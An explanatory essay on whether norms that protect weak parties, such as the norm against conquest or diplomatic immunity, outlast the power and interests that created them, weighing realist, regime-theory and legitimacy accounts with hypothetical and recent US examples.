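# Whether norms outlive the power and interests that created them

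## What it means for a norm to outlive its basis

A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for actors of a given kind, and those who break it face disapproval or a heavier sanction. Norms cover matters as small as tipping and as large as whether one state may annex another. Many norms that protect weak parties date from a time when strong parties had their own reasons to accept them, such as needing the weak as workers, soldiers or allies, or fearing what a rival would do. Social scientists disagree about what happens to such a norm once those reasons have gone. Some expect it to lapse, perhaps after a delay, while others think habit, conviction or mutual expectation can keep it in force.

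The question is urgent because AI systems may come to do the work and the fighting for which the powerful have so far needed other people. Humans would then have protections that date from a time when their labour and military service mattered, but the parties bound by those protections would need neither.

### The terms

The definition of a norm given above follows Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), whose article *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* underlies much later research on international norms. They distinguish norms from other rules by a quality of "oughtness", and say that people recognise a breach by the disapproval it draws. In *What Isn't a Norm?*, Jurkovich (2019) divides the concept into a sense of what is right, a specified actor and a specified action, and argues that a norm needs all three. American adults drink coffee in the morning, but nobody shames those who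 don't, so morning coffee is only a habit. Most people may agree that nobody should have to live on the streets, but unless this moral principle specifies who must house the homeless, no one can identify a violator.

Tipping is an everyday norm. The economist Azar argues that people tip mainly because it is the social norm and because they feel embarrassed and guilty if they leave nothing. An international example is the norm against conquest, under which states ought not to take other states' territory by force.

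A norm's basis is the distribution of power and the interests that explain why people or states adopted it. The usual story about the handshake is that an open hand showed a stranger that one held no weapon. For the norm against conquest, Fazal points in *State Death* to the United States, which she says has constrained would-be conquerors since 1945. Fazal and Gunitsky argue more broadly in *How Norms Die* that international norms often rest on the dominant power's preferences, and that expectations of legitimate behaviour may change when those preferences do.

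A norm's basis explains why it began, but not necessarily why it persists. Thelen (2013) credits the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe with the observation that the factors behind an institution's birth may differ from those that reproduce it over time. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, the economic historian Paul David (1994) gives the example of the handshake, which he says became purely customary at some point and carried on. He also gives a formal example, the US Federal Reserve, which still has twelve regional banks, a structure that reflects the influence of the national banks and clearing houses of the main financial centres over the 1913 law. He complains that economists tend to explain an arrangement by its current function, as if people could reshape institutions whenever they would benefit, which makes a norm without a function hard to explain. Drawing on the philosopher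 David Lewis, he argues instead that past conformity leads people to expect more of it, and that this expectation gives each of them a reason to conform.

A norm's scope is the set of parties it protects. Tipping, for example, covers waiters but not everyone else who serves diners. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) describes a limit to the scope of the norm against conquest, which protected the territory of Afghanistan and Iraq but not their governments. When the United States invaded the two countries, it toppled their governments but left their borders unchanged.

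A norm outlives its basis if, after that basis is gone, it still restrains people who could break it and are tempted to. Tipping is a partial example. Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of Tipping* (2020) describes the puzzle that diners pay extra after the meal has been served, often to a waiter they will never see again. A regular customer might tip to get good service next time, but a traveller lacks that interest and tips anyway, even though he could leave and keep the money. This shows that people follow a norm when one plausible interest in doing so is missing. It does not show that the norm's historical basis has gone, because there is no agreement on how tipping began. The international counterpart would be a great power that still honours its guarantee to a small state after it has stopped needing that state for anything.

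A norm is obsolete when nobody wants to do what it forbids, or nobody can, so compliance is no evidence that the norm restrains anyone. The handshake is arguably obsolete in this sense, at least as a rule about weapons. Few people now want to greet a stranger with a club in hand, so David's example is a good one of a custom outlasting its purpose but shows little about restraint. Similarly, navies today would fully comply with a treaty against chaining prisoners to the oars of war galleys, because they no longer use galleys.

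### Why compliance proves little, and a test

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) makes the best-known objection to measuring a norm by how often people obey it. It responds to scholars who had found that states generally comply with their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and who had concluded that enforcement matters little.

Downs and his colleagues reply with the example of a school orchestra. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either place and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that an orchestra short of rehearsal can choose easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. States can likewise sign treaties they would have little trouble keeping. Downs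 and his colleagues therefore want to know a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

They also show why the depth of an agreement matters, using a model of two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without one. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how heavily the states discount the future, but the general point carries over to norms that protect the weak. If a strong party has followed a norm when doing so required no sacrifice, that record is poor evidence of how it will behave when the norm requires a large one.

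Breaches are also a poor guide to whether a norm has survived. Krieger and Liese (2019), in *A Metamorphosis of International Law?*, argue that violations alone do not undo a norm so long as others disapprove of them or they remain exceptional. A state that explains why a norm does not apply to its case affirms that the norm is valid in general. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which felt obliged to justify its continued use of land mines in South Korea because a norm against them was emerging. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, go further, arguing that norms can survive even high levels of non-compliance.

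These authors mostly want to know whether a norm still exists, and for that purpose excuses are good evidence. A weak party has a narrower concern, which is whether the norm still holds anyone back. For that, four conditions have to be true together:

- The power or interest that originally supported the norm is gone.
- The strong party is able to violate the norm.
- It would gain by doing so.
- Its behaviour is still restrained.

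The condition about gain needs care because some disadvantages of breaking a norm exist only because the norm does. A traveller who leaves no tip saves money but feels guilty. If guilt counted, a person who had thoroughly absorbed a norm would never gain by breaking it, and no norm could meet the condition. The calculation should therefore leave out guilt, shame and the disapproval of others, as well as penalties that other states would impose because they think annexation wrong. It should include resistance from states that would fight because they fear a larger neighbour, since that is an ordinary interest. In practice the two motives mix, and historians will often disagree about the proportions.

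It can also be hard to establish that a norm's original support has gone, because that requires knowing what the support was. The familiar story about the handshake, for example, may not be true. If we are wrong about a norm's origin, the norm can seem to have outlived its basis when the real basis is still in place.

### What resembles persistence

A norm may hold for years after its support has gone because nobody has acted on the change yet. Scholars of international regimes (sets of rules and expectations that govern an area such as trade) noticed that regimes do not change in step with power. Krasner (1982), in *Regimes and the limits of realism*, compared international politics to tectonic plates and allowed for lags between a shift in the underlying causes and a change in the regime. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, counted such lags against the theory that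 strong regimes depend on one dominant state, since the theory could not explain them. A lag of this kind is compatible with both sides of the argument, because the norm may still collapse later. There is better evidence that a norm has outlived its basis when the strong party has clearly noticed its opportunity to act on the change and has more than once let it pass.

A norm is *obsolete* when the temptation to break it has disappeared along with its basis, as with the galleys. Percy and Sandholtz list obsolescence among the processes that other scholars mistake for the death of a norm. The opposite mistake is to count an obsolete norm as a success because everyone still follows it.

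A norm that loses its original basis can survive because it serves a new interest, as did the rule that a state's territorial waters extend three nautical miles from its coast. NOAA's *History of the Maritime Zones Under International Law* traces the rule to the "cannon shot" rule, by which a state controlled as much sea as its shore guns could reach, though at least one historian has doubted that the range of cannon explains the figure. By the twentieth century guns reached far beyond three miles, but Britain and the United States still defended the limit because narrow territorial waters suited a power with a large navy. *A 'Constitution for the Oceans'* (2025) describes the British, who saw themselves as guarantors of the freedom of the seas, holding out for three miles against states that wanted more. U.S. Naval Institute's *Three Mile Limit* (1967) quotes a legal adviser at the US State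 Department who in 1953 tied the country's security to the freedom and range of its warships and aircraft. The rule doesn't count as having outlived its basis, because it had acquired a new one: the states that upheld it stood to lose by giving it up. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea established a limit of twelve miles in 1982, according to PacIOOS's *Three Nautical Mile Limit*.

A strong party can keep professing a norm while narrowing the group to which it applies. Percy and Sandholtz note that American interrogation practices in the "war on terror" created exclusions and narrowed the definition of torture. The prohibition formally remained, but some prisoners lost its protection. Sometimes a norm's scope was narrower from the start than its wording suggested. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) used new data on attempted conquests and found that attempts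 to seize parts of states, unlike attempts to conquer whole states, remained far more common after 1945 than earlier studies had recognised. Counting only the states that ceased to exist would miss these attempts.

### A buffer state after the rivalry

Suppose that a small state, Middle, lies between two large rivals, North and South. Each wants it but knows that taking it would mean war with the other. They agree to leave it alone, and over time both come to describe its independence as a matter of right. Fazal found that buffer states are generally more likely than other states to disappear, because each rival fears that the other will move first. We assume Middle is an exception, where fear of war with each other has kept both rivals out.

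With invented numbers, North would gain 30 from holding Middle and lose 10 in occupying it. While the rivalry lasts, an invasion would also start a war with South in which North would lose 100, leaving it 80 worse off overall. Then the rivalry ends, and South no longer cares what happens to Middle. North would now gain 20 by invading. The norm's original basis is gone, and violating it is both feasible and profitable.

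If North annexes Middle within the year, fear of South had been restraining it all along. The language of right may still have had some independent existence, and North's excuses would be evidence of that, but it did not prevent the annexation. If North waits ten years and then annexes Middle, the wait was most likely a delay, because officials were slow to revise their plans or a treaty had to expire first. An observer in the ninth year could easily have mistaken that delay for the norm persisting.

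Suppose instead that North never invades. That alone doesn't settle whether the norm has outlived its basis. Middle's mines may have run out, so that Middle is now worth 5 but would still cost 10 to occupy, and North is no longer tempted. Or North's merchants may have come to depend on Middle's banks, which would close under occupation. Middle is then safe for as long as the banks are useful, much as it was under the rivalry, but a different interest now protects it. North might also leave Middle formally independent while taking a border province or choosing its government. Middle would still exist and the norm would have survived, but it would protect less than before.

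Persistence is a more demanding outcome. North's ministers know that annexation would bring them 20, they could carry it out, some of them propose it, and successive governments decline. Records of such a debate would be the best evidence available, because they would show that North had seen the gain and passed it up. But the most deeply internalized norms may leave no such records. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that people can take a norm so much for granted that conformity provokes no reaction. In that case no minister would raise the subject, and an outside observer could not tell whether the government found annexation unthinkable or had not yet thought of it.

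## The realist claim that norms follow power

Realists, who form one of the main schools in the study of international politics, would expect North to annex Middle soon after the rivalry ends. If North held off, they would look for a drawback to annexation or an interest that observers had missed. They reason from the condition in which states live to the rules that states make.

### The premises

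Realists start from anarchy, by which they mean that no authority stands above states. It doesn't imply disorder. Mearsheimer (1994) adds four assumptions in *The False Promise of International Institutions*. States always have some capacity to attack one another. They can never be certain of one another's intentions, which may also change. Their most basic motive is survival, and they think strategically about how to survive.

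Mearsheimer points out that no single assumption makes states aggressive, since survival is a defensive aim. Together, though, the assumptions give every state a reason to fear the others, because a state that trusts the wrong neighbour may be destroyed and has nobody to call on for rescue. He infers that states will try to gain as much power as they can relative to others. He acknowledges that some realists disagree and think states mainly want to preserve the existing balance of power. The disagreement matters to a country such as Middle, because a neighbour that wants every available advantage will take Middle when it has less to lose by doing so, while a neighbour content with its position might not.

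The British historian E. H. Carr gave the classic modern statement of the premise that rules reflect the interests of the strong in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He was attacking the liberals of the interwar years, who believed that what was good for the community of nations was good for each member. Carr thought this supposed harmony of interests suited the powers that already had what they wanted. Such a power gains most from a rule against changing borders by force, and can sincerely present its own advantage as the general good. Carr writes that "Morality is the product of power", a sentence Major Matt Domsalla quotes in his reading notes on the book. Carr was setting out the realist critique there, which was not his whole view. The National Interest's *E.H. Carr* denies that he was a "pure realist" and describes him as holding that people who have demolished one utopia still need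 to build another, which will also fall.

Carr describes a tendency but gives little explanation of its mechanism. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, supplies one for the rules of free trade. A large, advanced economy gains political power as well as income from open trade, because it depends less on trade than its partners do. It would lose less if trade stopped, so it can threaten to close its market to get other things it wants. Small states will generally accept openness because they benefit so much from trade. Medium-sized states may need persuading, and the leading state can offer them access to its market or compete ruinously with them in third countries. Open trade is therefore most likely while one state is pulling ahead of the rest.

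The premise has exceptions, including a rule that protects the weak. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, traces the principle that states should not intervene in each other's domestic affairs to two eighteenth-century legal theorists, Emmerich de Vattel and Christian Wolff. Latin American states championed it in the nineteenth century, and the United States did not formally accept it until the 1930s. A realist can reply that the United States accepted it when doing so had become convenient. That may be right, but then the interests of the strong explain only when the rule succeeded, not who wanted it. Ruggie, replying to Mearsheimer, argues that American policymakers after 1945 pursued power but also had institutional aims, such as the United Nations and European unification, which they pursued despite opposition from realists at home. If people who agreed about American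 power disagreed about which institutions to build, power alone did not determine the choice.

Realists conclude from their other premises that rules change when power does. If strong states uphold a rule because it serves them, and no higher authority enforces it, the rule loses its support once it stops serving them. The political economist Susan Strange drew this conclusion about international regimes, which she called "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or perceived national interest shifts (quoted in Krasner 1982, *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*). Krasner also cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's example of restraints in limited wars. In Korea the belligerents followed rules such as "do not bomb sanctuaries", but only from short-term calculation, and their behaviour changed as their interests and power did.

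### No effect, or an effect that gives way

Realists argue either that norms have no effect of their own or, more weakly, that they have some effect but give way when the stakes are high. Sometimes the same author moves between the two positions. Mearsheimer, for example, writes that institutions have "no independent effect on state behavior", but his central conclusion is only that their influence is minimal, and he allows that they matter on the margins.

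The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner defend something close to the strong version in *The Limits of International Law* (2005), at least for customary law, which consists of practices that states follow from a sense of legal obligation. They give four explanations for apparent compliance. States may be doing what they would have done anyway, coordinating as drivers do when they keep to one side of the road, cooperating in pairs because each can retaliate against the other, or yielding to coercion by a stronger state. In 1900 the US Supreme Court held that custom protected coastal fishing boats from capture in wartime. Goldsmith and Posner argue from the historical record that navies mostly left the boats alone because they were hardly worth capturing, and seized them when there was a military reason to.

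*The Promise of International Law*, a review of the book, quotes Goldsmith and Posner's denial that custom acts as "an exogenous influence on states' behavior", meaning an influence separate from the interests states already have. The reviewer replies that nothing in theory requires international law to be ineffective, whether it deals with two states or many. The book's argument is also limited because Goldsmith and Posner exclude any preference for obeying the law from a state's interests. This is a reasonable way to test how much can be explained without that preference, but even if interests explain the treatment of the fishing boats, that doesn't show that states lack the preference in other cases.

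The example of Middle helps show what would refute each version. North stood to gain 20 by invading once the rivalry was over. In the strong version, North gives the norm itself no weight, so it would invade for any gain. In the weak version, North gives the norm a modest weight, say 8, so it would forgo a gain of 5 but not a gain of 20.

If the strong version is a universal claim, one well-documented case of a state knowingly giving up even a small gain because of a norm would refute it. So would two states with similar power and interests that behaved differently because only one had adopted the norm. The weak version describes what usually happens, so refuting it would take states repeatedly giving up large gains because of norms. Britain's costly campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a leading candidate for a counterexample.

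These tests work only if we can estimate the gain without looking at what the state did. A realist who infers from North's restraint that North must have had an interest in restraint has made the theory impossible to refute. Mearsheimer's treatment of NATO runs a similar risk. He called the alliance an American tool for managing power in the face of the Soviet threat, and reported the realist expectation that, with the Soviet Union gone, it must either disappear or reconstitute itself on the basis of the new distribution of power. NATO had sixteen members when he wrote and thirty-two after Sweden joined in 2024. This growth looks like a failure for the theory unless the larger alliance, with its border farther east, counts as reconstituted, in which case the forecast ruled out very little.

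### Organized hypocrisy

Krasner's account of sovereignty is the most developed form of the weak version. In *Sovereignty* (1999), he uses "organized hypocrisy" for norms that last a long time although rulers frequently violate them. He distinguishes a logic of appropriateness, in which rulers ask what the rules require of someone in their position, from a logic of consequences, in which they ask which action will bring the best results. In a 2001 essay, he argues that the logic of consequences usually prevails in international politics, which is the weak version because he does not claim that it always does.

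The rules survive because rulers have reasons to profess them whether or not they follow them. Rulers have to satisfy several audiences, at home and abroad, that want different things. The rules also conflict, so a government can appeal to human rights to justify intervening in a neighbour's affairs, or to non-intervention to keep others out. Krasner finds that every major peace treaty from Westphalia in 1648 to Dayton in 1995 breached the model of the autonomous state in some way. *The durability of organized hypocrisy* (2011) nonetheless describes sovereignty as the dominant standard of appropriateness in political life.

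In the same essay, Krasner distinguishes sovereignty as legal recognition by other states from sovereignty as freedom from outside authority over domestic affairs. The communist states of eastern Europe had recognition throughout the Cold War, while the Soviet Union deeply penetrated their domestic institutions. Recognizing these states required little sacrifice from the Soviet Union, but letting them choose their own governments would have required a great deal, and it did not do so. The example fits the argument by Downs and his colleagues that compliance is easy when an agreement requires little.

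But Krasner's count of breaches overstates how often the strong override the weak. Many are voluntary, such as the human rights agreements that governments chose to sign and the European Union, whose members agreed to pool some of their authority. A powerful state makes a weaker one worse off only in the breaches he classes as coercion or imposition. He also grants that much of international politics is consistent with the sovereign state model. And we can't tell from a list of violations how many more there would have been without the norm.

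### Why rules may lag behind power

The main amendment to the realist argument is that power and interests create rules, but the rules do not change as soon as power and interests do. In *Regimes and the limits of realism*, Krasner gives two reasons why a regime may be partly autonomous, which he calls lag and feedback.

During a lag, governments may not notice that power has shifted, or may be unsure how far, and the gap between the rule and the power behind it widens until a crisis makes it impossible to ignore. The comparison with tectonic plates suggests that the adjustment will be abrupt, so a party that relied on the lag would get little warning of its end. The lag has no fixed length, but if it rests on inattention alone, one would expect it to last years, perhaps until the next crisis or change of government.

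Feedback can last longer because the rule changes the causes that produced it. A regime may change what states want, or strengthen groups that then defend it. Krasner had already described such a case in his 1976 article. Britain began cutting tariffs in the 1820s, repealed the Corn Laws, which had protected its farmers, in 1846, and signed a free-trade treaty with France in 1860. The policy enriched people whose business depended on openness, notably the bankers of the City of London. Germany turned to protection in 1879 and much of Europe followed, but Britain did not finally abandon free trade until 1931 and 1932. Krasner concludes that societal groups strengthened by earlier policy kept Britain, and later the United States, from adjusting policy to the interests of the state.

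British free trade outlasted the conditions that favoured it by about half a century if we count from the German tariff, or closer to thirty years if we count from about 1900, when Britain's economic lead was clearly slipping. The United States shows a lag in the other direction. It came out of the First World War as the world's largest economy and, by Krasner's theory, should have wanted open trade, but it raised tariffs in 1922 and 1930 and began to move toward open trade only in 1934. Feedback thus seems to preserve a policy for about a generation or two, as long as the groups the policy has strengthened keep their influence. To last this way, a norm that protects the weak would need such a group among the strong, or one that the strong must listen to.

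These irregularities refine the original theory, but they also pose a problem for it. *Problematic Lucidity* (2011) notes that only half of Krasner's six cases supported his proposition that strong economic regimes depend on a hegemon, a single dominant state.

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) argues that maintaining a regime is less demanding than creating one. This explanation does not require anyone to be inattentive or captured by an interest group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trade regime costs 100 to negotiate and 5 a year to run, and that its members together gain 12 a year from it. If governments look ten years ahead and treat all years alike, they compare a gain of 120 with a cost of 150 and don't build it. If a hegemon pays 60 of the initial cost, the rest face a cost of only 90, and the regime is worth building. When the hegemon declines years later, the 100 is already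 spent, so members compare a gain of 12 a year with a cost of 5 and keep the regime. They would keep it even if the gain fell by half, to 6 a year.

A regime of this kind should last as long as its yearly benefits exceed the cost of running it, possibly indefinitely, and fail fairly soon after they no longer do. It can survive the loss of a dominant power as long as its members still share an interest in the rule. Keohane's argument therefore gives little reason to expect that a rule will last if it protects a party whose protection benefits nobody else. If the strong gain nothing from a rule and keeping it costs them 5 a year, the money they once spent negotiating it is no reason to continue.

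Scholars disagree about how long, if at all, the postwar trade rules outlasted American hegemony. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalls arguing in 1984 that the United States had already lost the ability to make and enforce the rules of the world economy, but that cooperation could persist. By that dating, the trade rules outlasted American hegemony by some forty years. Strange, and according to Krasner most European scholars, denied that power had fundamentally shifted. If they were right, the rules still had their original backer and there was no long lag to explain.

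G. John Ikenberry, an American political scientist, presents lock-in as a deliberate strategy. His *After Victory* (2001) studies the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. The winner of such a war has more power than it is likely to have later. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. The winner can offer to limit its freedom of action by joining institutions in which weaker states have a voice. In return, those states agree to an order that they might otherwise resist as they recover. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better placed to make this offer, because outsiders can watch and lobby an open government. As ministries, laws and firms adapt to the institutions, leaving becomes harder.

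Under this mechanism, an order should last for decades, well past the leading state's peak and possibly until another great war. The growing losses from leaving are supposed to restrain every member, but they may not restrain all members equally. By Krasner's reasoning about trade, a large economy loses less than its partners when exchange stops, so the strongest member may continue to have the least to lose by leaving.

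### The United States leaves rules it sponsored

In 2025 the United States began to withdraw from parts of the order it had sponsored after 1945. This is an imperfect test of the lag argument, because the withdrawal came from a new government's different view of American interests, not from a collapse of American power. But Strange's claim covers changes in perceived interest as well as in power, and if institutions lock in their leading member, they should have done so in this case.

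Most-favoured-nation treatment, a central rule of world trade, generally requires a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that lowers a tariff for one member to lower it for all. On 2 April 2025 President Trump signed an order that put a 10 percent duty on imports from nearly every country and set higher rates for dozens of them. Rates that vary by country are hard to reconcile with the rule.

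For Krasner, such a breach is more serious if it challenges a regime's principles. Spies who pose as diplomats weaken the regime that protects envoys, but they leave its principles unchallenged because they hide what they do. Iran challenged those principles when it approved the seizure of American diplomats. By that standard, the tariffs challenged the norm, because the US government announced them and defended unequal treatment as fair.

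Other states mostly kept following the rule among themselves. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the director-general of the WTO, said in 2025 that about 72 percent of world goods trade still took place on most-favoured-nation terms, down from about 80 percent. The United States buys roughly 13 percent of the world's imports, so its tariffs could account for the whole decline. Governments were less consistent in dealing with Washington. China and Canada retaliated with tariffs without waiting for a WTO ruling, and the European Union agreed in August 2025 to remove its duties on American industrial goods but did not extend the concession to every WTO member.

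The WTO's Appellate Body, which ruled on appeals in trade disputes, lost the ability to hear new cases in December 2019. Every member had to approve its judges, and the United States had blocked new appointments. The European Union, China and others set up a substitute in 2020, and Britain joined it in 2025. It binds only the members that choose to take part, and the United States has not joined.

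The pattern in other bodies was similar. On his first day in office, Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and both withdrawals took effect in January 2026. That month he also directed his government to leave 66 other international bodies and agreements, including the UN's framework convention on climate change. Argentina announced that it would follow the United States out of the WHO, but no other country had left the Paris Agreement when the American withdrawal took effect. The WHO's remaining members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. They also cut the organisation's planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

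Rules that the other states could apply among themselves therefore lasted, while functions that needed American money or consent shrank or stopped. Keohane's argument roughly predicts this, since the remaining members still gained from the rules and did not need to renegotiate them. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that institutions lock in the state that leads them. Treaty commitments did not prevent the tariffs, though domestic law interrupted them. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency statute Trump had relied on did not authorise tariffs, and he turned to another statute that permits a temporary surcharge. The court based its decision on an act of Congress, not on WTO rules. Krasner had argued in 2001 that lock-in mechanisms are weaker between states than within a well-established one.

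The other states have kept these rules for less than two years, which is well within the lags that Krasner described, so some of the rules may yet fail. Even if they hold, the states that kept them still had an interest in them, so their conduct is little evidence of restraint without such an interest. The conduct of the United States is closer to the situation of North and Middle. Its government decided that several rules did it more harm than good, had the power to break or leave them, and did so within months. Trade partners and health agencies could carry on without the United States, with some losses, but Middle would have no such option if North invaded.

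## Coercion, self-interest and legitimacy as reasons to comply

Realists mostly explain compliance by fear or advantage. A state that follows a rule only for these reasons will stop when both are gone. But its officials may also think the rule is right, which would give them a reason to comply even without enforcement or benefit. The political scientist Ian Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), calls these three reasons coercion, self-interest and legitimacy. Alexander Wendt, in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), treats them as three degrees of internalization, from a rule an actor merely knows about to one that has become part of its identity.

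### Three reasons to leave an envoy alone

Coercion, self-interest or legitimacy could each explain why states respect diplomatic immunity. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, a host state may not arrest a foreign diplomat or enter an embassy without permission. If a diplomat misbehaves, the host's main remedy is to expel them. Suppose Middle, the small state between two large rivals, keeps an ambassador in North's capital. North's intelligence service would like to read her papers and could easily break into the embassy, but it never has.

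North may be refraining from raids because South has threatened to retaliate. In Hurd's account, an actor that obeys under coercion cares about the rule only as a signal of what will bring punishment. He expects an order that relies on coercion to require heavy spending on surveillance and to get little compliance when the enforcer isn't watching. One of his examples is the border between Iran and Iraq, which shifted in the 1970s and 1980s with the balance of forces between them.

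Or North may have its own embassy in Middle and want its staff left alone in return. Unlike a coerced state, a self-interested one restrains itself. But in Hurd's account, such a state values the rule only for its benefits. It keeps recalculating and will leave the arrangement as soon as it finds a better one.

Finally, North's officials may comply because they think an ambassador's papers are off limits. Hurd defines legitimacy as an actor's belief that it ought to obey a rule, whether or not the rule is just. Once an actor holds this belief, the rule shapes how the actor sees its own interests. Hurd therefore rejects the common idea that legitimacy can be identified by finding actors who obey against their own interests, because an actor that has absorbed the rule feels no such conflict. Researchers can avoid this problem by excluding guilt and the norm's other effects when they calculate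 an actor's interests.

A state's reason for complying can change over time. Hurd thinks most social structures begin in coercion or self-interest and may acquire legitimacy later, partly because governing by force takes a lot of resources and the powerful have an incentive to justify themselves. He argues that a rule which began in coercion works differently once people accept it. If he is right, whether a protective norm lasts depends on whether the powerful came to believe in it before their other reasons for complying disappeared.

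### When the enforcer leaves or the gains vanish

Wendt predicts that an actor that complies under compulsion will break the norm when the compulsion stops, and that one that complies for gain should change its behaviour as soon as the disadvantages outweigh the benefits. Applying the three reasons to the embassy gives the following results.

| North's only reason to comply | South withdraws its threat | North stops benefiting from immunity | Both happen |
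|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | North raids the embassy | No change, because North never complied for the benefits | North raids |
| Self-interest | No change while the benefits exceed the value of the papers | North raids, unless South's threat now deters it | North raids |
| Legitimacy | No change | No change | No change while the belief lasts |

Real states usually have several reasons to comply at once, so the middle columns are less informative than they look. Suppose the ambassador's papers are worth 10 to North, but a raid would lose it 15 through South's retaliation and 12 through mistreatment of its own diplomats in Middle. Either loss is enough to deter a raid. If South loses interest, North still leaves the embassy alone to avoid the loss of 12, and an observer might wrongly credit its principles. North's restraint would be good evidence of belief only after it had also closed its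 embassy in Middle, because a raid would then bring a clear gain.

Legitimacy is therefore the only one of the three that predicts persistence in the demanding sense, but the prediction has limits. Hurd notes that people may accept a rule because of its content or because of the procedure or body that produced it. If North's officials respected immunity mainly out of respect for an international order that has since collapsed, they may stop believing in the rule too. Wendt writes that actors who have fully internalized a norm remove the option of breaking it from their "decision tree", which would mean that no gain could tempt them. Persistence doesn't require a belief that strong, because one that outweighs a gain of 10 but not one of 100 would still protect the ambassador most of the time.

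### Consequences, roles and beliefs

The organization theorists James March and Johan Olsen distinguished a logic of consequences (acting for the best results) from a logic of appropriateness (acting as one's position requires), and Krasner applied this distinction to sovereignty. Coercion and self-interest belong to the logic of consequences. Legitimacy belongs to the logic of appropriateness, which also covers habit and duties that people perform without thinking much about whether they agree with them.

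An actor that asks what is appropriate may still harm a weak party, because its duties can conflict. North's intelligence chief may recognize a duty to respect embassies and a duty to prevent an attack that he thinks Middle is helping to plan. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that choosing between such duties can take sophisticated reasoning, though of a different kind from working out which option best serves the actor's interests.

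In a 2005 article on socialization in European institutions, Jeffrey Checkel distinguished two ways people can stop calculating what they gain from following a norm. Some learn a role and play it because those around them expect it, whatever they privately think. Others come to believe that the group's norms are right. For example, two national officials on a committee in Brussels might both learn to seek compromise there. The one who was playing a role might drop the habit within a month of going home, while the one who came to believe in compromise would argue for it in her own ministry. Wendt writes of states that "try on" an identity for gain, whereas Checkel's role-players no longer consider what they gain.

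Role-playing should therefore continue, at least for a time, after the enforcer and the benefits are gone, but it may not survive a change of setting. If North's foreign ministry keeps its staff and routines, officials may go on treating the embassy as untouchable long after any of them could explain why. If a new government fills the ministry with outsiders, the restraint could end even though nobody has changed their mind.

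### How norms gain adherents

Finnemore and Sikkink's "life cycle" describes how a norm spreads from a few believers to general acceptance in three stages (emergence, cascade and internalization), each with its own actors and motives.

A norm emerges because particular people campaign for it. Finnemore and Sikkink call them norm entrepreneurs, and one of their examples is Henry Dunant. After his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention, which protected wounded soldiers and medical staff. Norm entrepreneurs act mostly from empathy, altruism or commitment to an ideal. They rely on persuasion and need an organization to work from.

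If a norm's advocates persuade enough states, the norm cascades, and governments begin to adopt it even without domestic demand. States that already follow it, along with international organizations and activist networks, press the rest through praise, censure and sometimes material sanctions. Governments give in because approval abroad improves their standing at home, because they want to belong, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalization, people follow the norm routinely, mostly because of professional training and habit, and stop debating it.

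Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade at roughly a third of all states. Their main evidence is women's suffrage. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states, about a third of those then existing, to give women the vote. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. By May 1997 about sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and by the end of that year more than 120 had signed the Ottawa treaty. It also matters which states adopt a norm. The support of France and Britain, which both produced land mines, probably counted for more than that of a country that had never made or used any.

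They present the figure as tentative and acknowledge that nobody has explained why norms tip when they do. A threshold that fits two successful campaigns in hindsight is not much use for forecasting. But the suffrage case counts against a simple version of the claim that norms follow power. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first countries to give women the vote, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later.

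In the life cycle account, norms start with conviction, while Hurd expects most rules to start with force or advantage. The two accounts are compatible because the campaigners who start a norm are usually not the governments that later adopt it. A count of adopters can therefore badly overstate the number of believers. A government that gave women the vote in 1948 to look modern was responding to pressure from its peers, and we can't tell from the adoption alone whether it would have kept the norm if that pressure had stopped. Habit may since have turned such adoptions into conviction, but showing that would take separate evidence.

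Finnemore and Sikkink say much less about how norms decline. They recognize that many new norms never reach the tipping point and that an established norm may later have to compete with a new one. They also suggest that a war or depression can discredit the norms people associate with the losing side or the failed policy. But their model has no separate stage for decline, with its own actors, motives and mechanisms. The model does not show whether a norm would unravel once a third of states had abandoned it, or whether habit could sustain it after the pressures that formed the habit had gone.

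### Why ordinary conduct does not reveal the reason

As long as South's threat stands and North has diplomats in Middle, North will leave the embassy alone whatever its motive. Hurd considers five kinds of evidence of a state's motive: how often states comply, the reasons they give for complying, their excuses when they don't, whether other powerful actors defend a threatened rule, and whether coercion and self-interest can be ruled out. He thinks none is conclusive. But he objects to assuming self-interest or coercion until somebody proves otherwise, because proving that a state acted from fear or calculation is just as hard as proving that it acted from belief in the rule's legitimacy.

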